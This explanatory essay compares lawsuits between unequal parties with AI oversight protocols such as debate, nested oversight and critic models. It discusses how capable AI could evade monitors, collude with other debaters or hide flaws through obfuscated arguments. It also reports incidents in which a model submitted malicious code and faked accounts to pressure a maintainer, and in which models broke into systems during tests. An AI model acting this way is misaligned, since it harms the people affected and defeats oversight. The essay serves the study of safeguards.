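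1. Results in court move with the capability gap between the parties, as well as with the merits of the case.
2. The causes of that movement would also operate against an AI opponent.
3. The gap between an advanced AI system and its opponent could exceed any gap seen in court.
4. Known substitutes for an equal opponent would not close the gap.
5. Therefore, a safeguard that relies on the weaker side to expose the stronger becomes unreliable as the gap grows.

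In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, the economists Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) modeled lawsuits in which each side's success depends on who was really at fault and how much effort each side makes. In their model, how close the court comes to justice depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind research plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI systems at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability between a system and its overseer widens.

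The claims about causes and substitutes are mostly inferences, because the court researchers studied tenants, debtors and unions, not AI. The conclusion is also an inference, although some AI researchers have measured how often weaker models catch stronger ones.

### A better opponent or a missing one

The biggest effects in court occur when one side is absent or has no lawyer. Most debt defendants who lose never answer the claim. In New Jersey's pay disputes, Ashenfelter and Dahl found that when both sides had lawyers, the second fully offset the first, but they too compared having a lawyer with having none. An AI system in a debate faces an opponent that argues back, so the closest court evidence comes from cases in which both sides had an advocate and one was better.

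There is much less of that evidence, and most of the effects are smaller. Philadelphia's public defenders cut life sentences sharply, but they also had more staff and better pay arrangements than the private lawyers. Their effect on murder convictions was modest and uncertain. In Nevada, each extra year of a public defender's experience changed sentences only slightly.

These results have two possible explanations. Skill may matter less once both sides are competent, in which case a brilliant opponent is only slightly more dangerous than a good one. Or lawyers may be close in ability, since they go through similar training and pass similar exams, and small gaps produce small effects. If the second explanation is right, a huge gap between two advocates might have a huge effect. Court records can't show which explanation is right, because no court has a lawyer ten times as capable as the others.

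The court evidence strongly supports the claim that having no advocate changes results, but gives weaker support to the claim that having a worse advocate does. AI experiments also don't settle whether adversarial safeguards would hold against a far more capable AI, because the debates that OpenAI's o3 usually won were about questions with no correct answers.

### Which causes carry over

Default does the most damage in court, but designers of AI safeguards can largely prevent it. A developer who runs a debate can make sure an opponent always appears. Default becomes a problem again if an AI system's actions stand unless someone objects in time. A person who must review 5,000 actions a day will leave most of them unanswered, much like a defendant who never opened the summons.

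Complicated procedure kept many people in Philadelphia from getting uncontested divorces. It should also be less of a problem for AI safeguards, because the developer writes the rules and can explain them to both sides or build them into the software.

Missing facts are a more serious problem. In the invented eviction case with ten relevant facts, the tenant lost because he could present only one of the six in his favor. Someone checking 100,000 lines of code written by an AI system may similarly know of only one of its six flaws. The system has no reason to mention the other five if it gains by getting the code approved.

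AI debate has a version of this problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, that can arise even when the debaters are equally matched. As *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes it, one debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but still have to guess where the error is. If there are 1,000 smaller claims and the opponent can challenge one, the false argument survives 99.9% of the time.

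The advantage of repeat play also applies to AI systems, and training may make it stronger. A landlord's lawyer gets to know a judge over hundreds of cases. An AI system whose rewards depend on a judge's decisions can practice against that judge far more often, and training reinforces whatever wins. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write ever longer objections in this way. Two debaters trained like this might be evenly matched while both get better at exploiting the judge.

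### Gaps larger than any in court

Nobody can measure the gap in capability between a future AI system and its overseers, but the contest model introduced earlier shows why the size of that gap might matter. In that model, an opponent's advantage in advocacy multiplies the odds against a party without limit. In an equally plausible version, any advantage above threefold adds nothing. The table compares the two versions for a party with a fairly good case (q = 0.7).

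| Opponent's advantage | Chance of winning, no limit | Chance of winning, capped at threefold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Threefold | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tenfold | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| A hundredfold | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Court data can't show which version is right, because the two are identical up to a threefold advantage and the data hardly go beyond it. The largest effect of a lawyer in the New Jersey cases was to multiply an employer's odds by 3.5. That is slightly above the cap, but only 61 of those cases had no lawyer on either side, so the true factor could easily be three. A prediction for a tenfold advantage therefore depends on the choice of formula, not on court data.

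To have an even chance against an opponent with a tenfold advantage, the weaker side needs a case with q = 0.91 without the cap and only q = 0.75 with it. But even with the cap, a party whose case has q = 0.70 loses more often than it wins. If a safeguard has to work nine times out of ten, the weaker side needs q = 0.96 with the cap.

Advocacy might also matter less at every level, which is closer to what Hirshleifer and Osborne mean by the decisiveness of effort. If a tenfold advantage only doubled the opponent's odds, the party with the 70% case would still win 54% of the time. An adversarial safeguard could therefore survive a large gap in skill if its designers could make skill less decisive.

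Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on when extra ability stops helping in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They propose that skill at any game goes through three phases as general ability rises. A player first needs a minimum ability to play at all, then improves steadily, and finally stops gaining from more ability.

Researchers tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever the opponent then adds, the player can add enough to make the two turns sum to five. The players were computer programs that language models had written from a description of the rules. Performance followed the three phases and leveled off once models found the winning strategy. A player who moves first and knows this strategy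 can beat any opponent, however intelligent. Disputes about whether a long research report is honest probably have no such strategy, so it is unclear how soon greater ability would stop helping there.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games in which an opponent tried to escape an overseer's detection or mislead the overseer. The last column shows how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. In chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favor.

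| Game | Overseer's task | What happened as general ability rose | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among six players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge between two debaters | Judges improved, debaters' scores stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
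| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improved, attackers' scores stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far, but its 51.7% is barely better than the roughly 50% a judge would get by choosing between two answers at random. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' scores to be flat because the two debaters oppose each other. If both improve together, their gains should roughly cancel out, as the effects of New Jersey's lawyers did. The gains wouldn't cancel out if only the dishonest debater improved, so the flat scores don't show that extra ability is harmless.

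The code game gives a slightly better hint of a limit. More capable models were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked, but the working flaws were no harder for the overseer to spot. These were simple flaws in short programs, written by models available in early 2025. Engels and colleagues note that real attacks can spread across many files.

Shah and colleagues don't expect a safeguard to hold against an unlimited gap in capability. They assume that AI abilities will improve without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test each method on slightly stronger systems and deal with much more powerful ones later. If so, developers who had a way to detect failures would see a safeguard start to fail before the gap became enormous.

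### Giving the weaker side AI help

Courts have found few cheap substitutes for a lawyer. Help with their first court document gave San Mateo tenants better defenses but didn't help them keep their homes. Unlike a tenant, though, an overseer could get an exact copy of the opposing AI.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training both debaters through self-play. The debaters start out equal, so the argument about a weaker party exposing a stronger one doesn't directly apply, but the gap between the debaters and the judge remains. A closer comparison from court would be two excellent lawyers in front of a juror who barely follows the case. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that debate helps only if the judge has some minimum level of ability, and say that experiments with people are needed to find out whether human judges reach it.

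If developers don't trust a copy of the most capable system, they could start with a weaker system they do trust. That system would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table are for this method, not a single contest. Every step has to succeed, so splitting the capability gap into smaller ones helps only in some games.

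For example, suppose the overseer and the opponent are evenly matched when their general abilities are equal, and every point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game. By the chess formula, an overseer facing a 400-point gap wins about 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step has a 24% chance of success, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. But if the rules give the overseer a 400-point head start at each step, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps both succeed 58% of the time, and four steps all succeed 52% of the time. A chain of overseers can therefore raise the chance of success when the rules already favor the overseer, but lowers it when the rules are even.

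### When checking is easier than arguing

The weaker side may not need to match the stronger one if errors are easier to check than to hide. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that writes a contract several thousand pages long. A human lawyer would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can quickly see whether the flaw is real. Debate depends on lies being easier to expose than to sustain, and Shah and colleagues say researchers are still trying to establish when this is true.

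The evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which people with an AI critic caught more bugs in code than people working alone. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize. Checking might keep pace if the critic improves along with the system it reviews, but if only the system improves, its errors get harder to find.

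Formal proof is the clearest case in which advocacy can't change the result. A simple program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, and it will reject an invalid step however persuasive the explanation. Physical tests and documents that nobody can forge also limit what a skilled advocate can achieve. For example, a lawyer can't make a broken heater work during an inspection. These limits are a reason to expect something like the capped version of the contest model wherever such checks exist.

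However, the stronger side may still win even when its advantage is capped. The landlord in the ten-fact example had only four facts to present, and no lawyer could have added a fifth, but the tenant still lost by four to one. A proof also covers only the statement that someone wrote down. A program can verify that software meets its specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want.

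*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general answer, in which the weaker side doesn't need to know where the error is. Suppose an AI system, Alice, claims that a statistical method is sound because most of 99 published papers support it, and lists 66 as supporting it. If the method doesn't have majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If the opponent, Bob, checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the method. If he checks sixteen, he has only about a 1% chance of finding none.

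If a paper is too complicated for a person to judge, Alice has to break the claim about it into smaller claims, and Bob picks again. With three layers of 99 claims, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Nobody could check them all, but if Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each layer, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in one run out of 64. In about 190 runs, he would have a 95% chance of catching the lie, and a person would only have to judge one small claim per run.

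Bob's method works whatever Alice does, so she gains nothing by being far more capable than he is. The earlier prover-estimator protocol gave a weaker guarantee. The right reply could depend on the dishonest debater's strategy in complicated ways, and the guarantee covered questions only on average, while the method of Li and colleagues covers each question separately.

These mathematical results assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly and can tell whether Alice has broken up a claim properly. If Alice can also mislead them about a single paper, Bob's random choices won't help. The guarantee also doesn't cover conclusions that a single error could overturn. But the results show that the claim about substitutes is too strong as a general statement, because a known method would let a weaker opponent expose a stronger one on at least some kinds of question, if people judge the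 smallest claims correctly.

### Judges who stick to the rules

A judge who applies fixed rules might also leave less room for advocacy. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment first run on 61 US federal judges, this time with GPT-5 as the judge. A passenger had sued the driver after a car accident and was due $750,000 for pain and suffering. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would limit this to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no limit.

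The versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, which rule governed the choice of law, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Some of the judges' departures from that answer may have been deliberate, because one of the two rules gave them discretion. Neither GPT-5 nor the human judges favored the more sympathetic party.

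This suggests that an AI judge can resist one kind of irrelevant influence. The experiment didn't vary how well each side argued, so it can't show whether an outstanding brief would have led GPT-5 to the wrong answer. It also used a dispute with a settled answer and facts that an earlier judge had already found. But in most of the eviction and debt cases where unequal representation matters, the problem is that nobody has presented the facts to the judge.

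### Where courts and AI oversight differ

Lawyers have reasons not to cheat that an AI system may lack. A lawyer who lies to a judge risks a fine, the loss of a license and, in serious cases, prison. Nobody can disbar an AI system, and the prospect of retraining would deter one only if it acted to avoid being retrained. Such a system would also have a reason to hide what it had done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that during one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

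Two AI debaters might also cooperate against the judge, which a landlord and a tenant have little reason to do. Two copies of one model may have similar goals. Engels et al. and Shah et al. both warn that AI systems meant to check each other could collude. Rewarding only one winner discourages collusion, but may not prevent it if the debaters care about something other than the reward.

A mistake may also do far more harm. An eviction court that decides one case in ten wrongly does a lot of harm, but to one household at a time, and an appeal or a new trial can sometimes undo it. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and even a safeguard that worked in 99 cases out of 100 might be too weak to protect against those.

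Other differences favor the overseer. A developer can read an AI system's records, test it and retrain it, while a tenant can't read the private notes of the landlord's lawyer. Courts almost never learn who should have won, but a developer can measure how often a judge is right on questions with known answers before relying on the judge for harder ones. Such testing helps only if the judge's accuracy carries over to questions nobody can answer.

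Developers can erase an AI debater's memory, which a lawyer questioning a landlord cannot do. Shah and colleagues describe a form of cross-examination, proposed by Barnes and Christiano, in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask directly whether a statement is true. The answer then goes back into the main debate. A dishonest debater that makes opposite claims in different lines of argument risks contradicting itself, because it no longer knows which answer it needs.

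The scale at which AI systems work limits inspection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts from tests with internet access that the first search had missed.

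Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No tenant could carry out such a search, but the company had missed an incident while looking for that kind of behavior, and it relied on one of its own models to do most of the reading.

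Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal its motives either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that models from several companies gave invalid justifications for harmful actions. The researchers think this could make monitoring harder.

The power to inspect an AI system also belongs to its developer, not to everyone the system affects. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), an article on legal challenges to automated decisions, argues that people often have to win access to the evidence before a court will consider whether their complaint is right. Many cases therefore end because of the challenger's resources or the organization's secrecy rather than the merits. Challengers who got access usually won, but the article attributes this to selection, since lawyers and judges may favor stronger cases from the start. A customer or regulator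 without access to the system's records is in a position closer to a tenant's than to a developer's.

### Who loses if nobody objects

In debt courts, the plaintiff usually wins if the defendant doesn't respond. A designer can set the opposite default for an AI system, so that its action goes ahead only if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and a reviewer spots five of the harmful ones. If actions go ahead unless the reviewer objects, the other 15 harmful actions go ahead. If each action needs the reviewer's approval instead, the reviewer may have time to examine and approve only 600 of the safe actions, along with three harmful ones that look safe. Requiring approval therefore prevents 12 of the 15 harmful actions that would otherwise go ahead, but also blocks 380 useful ones.

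Delays and lost work give people a reason to approve things without reading them, and a reviewer who does that provides no more protection than one who says nothing. California's courts often approved default judgments that lacked the required documents.

### Who has to prove the case

A designer can also make the stronger side prove its claim to a higher standard. In the contest model, this divides that side's odds of winning by some number. If an AI system has a tenfold advantage in advocacy, dividing its odds by ten would cancel the advantage, and a system whose case would win 70% of the time against an equally skilled advocate would still win 70% of the time.

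But if the advantage is only threefold, the same burden is too heavy. A system with a 70% case would then win only 41% of the time, and people would reject sound advice more often than they accepted it. Setting the burden correctly requires knowing how large the advantage is, which court data can't provide.

Li and colleagues avoid having to estimate it by making Alice lose if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If she lists only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the method, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rule requires her to offer an argument with some room for error.

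The drawback is that some true claims lose. Even if exactly 50 papers support the method, Alice would have no acceptable way to show it. An argument with 50 steps that must all be right has the same problem, unless Alice can find a more robust way to make it. Many engineering and mathematical arguments have this form. Formal proof can handle some of them, but not a chain of 50 human judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. A substantially better protocol would have to use that knowledge, for example by predicting which kinds of claim people tend to get wrong.

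### How much each side can say

An AI system can produce more text than anyone can read, so limiting volume removes an advantage that has little to do with being right. American courts already have such a limit in Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of misleading the jury, wasting time or needlessly repeating other evidence. *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* cites this rule and suggests training AI debaters not to make such arguments, or having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

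A commenter on the essay questioned whether evidence rules evolved to find the truth, since people who change the rules can be mistaken about what misleads juries. Even good rules for human jurors may not cover the arguments that mislead an AI judge. A mediator would also need to recognize misleading arguments from a system more capable than the mediator. A word limit avoids that difficulty because enforcing it takes no judgment.

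A word limit does little harm when errors are easy to point out. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings, and the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. But the tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, where one failed example can show that an answer is wrong. Explaining why a long contract fails to do what the client wanted could take more than 150 words, and a strict limit would then favor the side with the simpler argument.

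### A judge who can investigate

A designer can also let the judge look for evidence, as hearing officers do in Massachusetts unemployment cases. With an AI system, the judge might run the code, repeat an experiment, or question several copies of the system separately and compare their answers.

Letting the judge ask questions may not be enough. In preliminary tests with one model, Elasky and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy. A hearing officer knows which documents matter in a dispute over a firing because there have been thousands of similar disputes, but a judge examining a new kind of AI research has no similar cases to draw on. The less the judge understands, the more the judge's questions will depend on what the debaters have chosen to mention.

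Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic before using it, to see whether it recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. The same test could show whether an investigating judge finds errors that the debaters miss. It requires questions with known answers, and someone has to keep writing harder ones as the systems improve.

Investigation is also slow and expensive, and a judge who forms a theory early may look only for evidence that fits it. If the AI system under review keeps the logs or controls the computers the judge uses for tests, it could influence what the judge finds. Developers would have to maintain separate records and equipment that the system can't alter, and pay for them even when the judge finds nothing.
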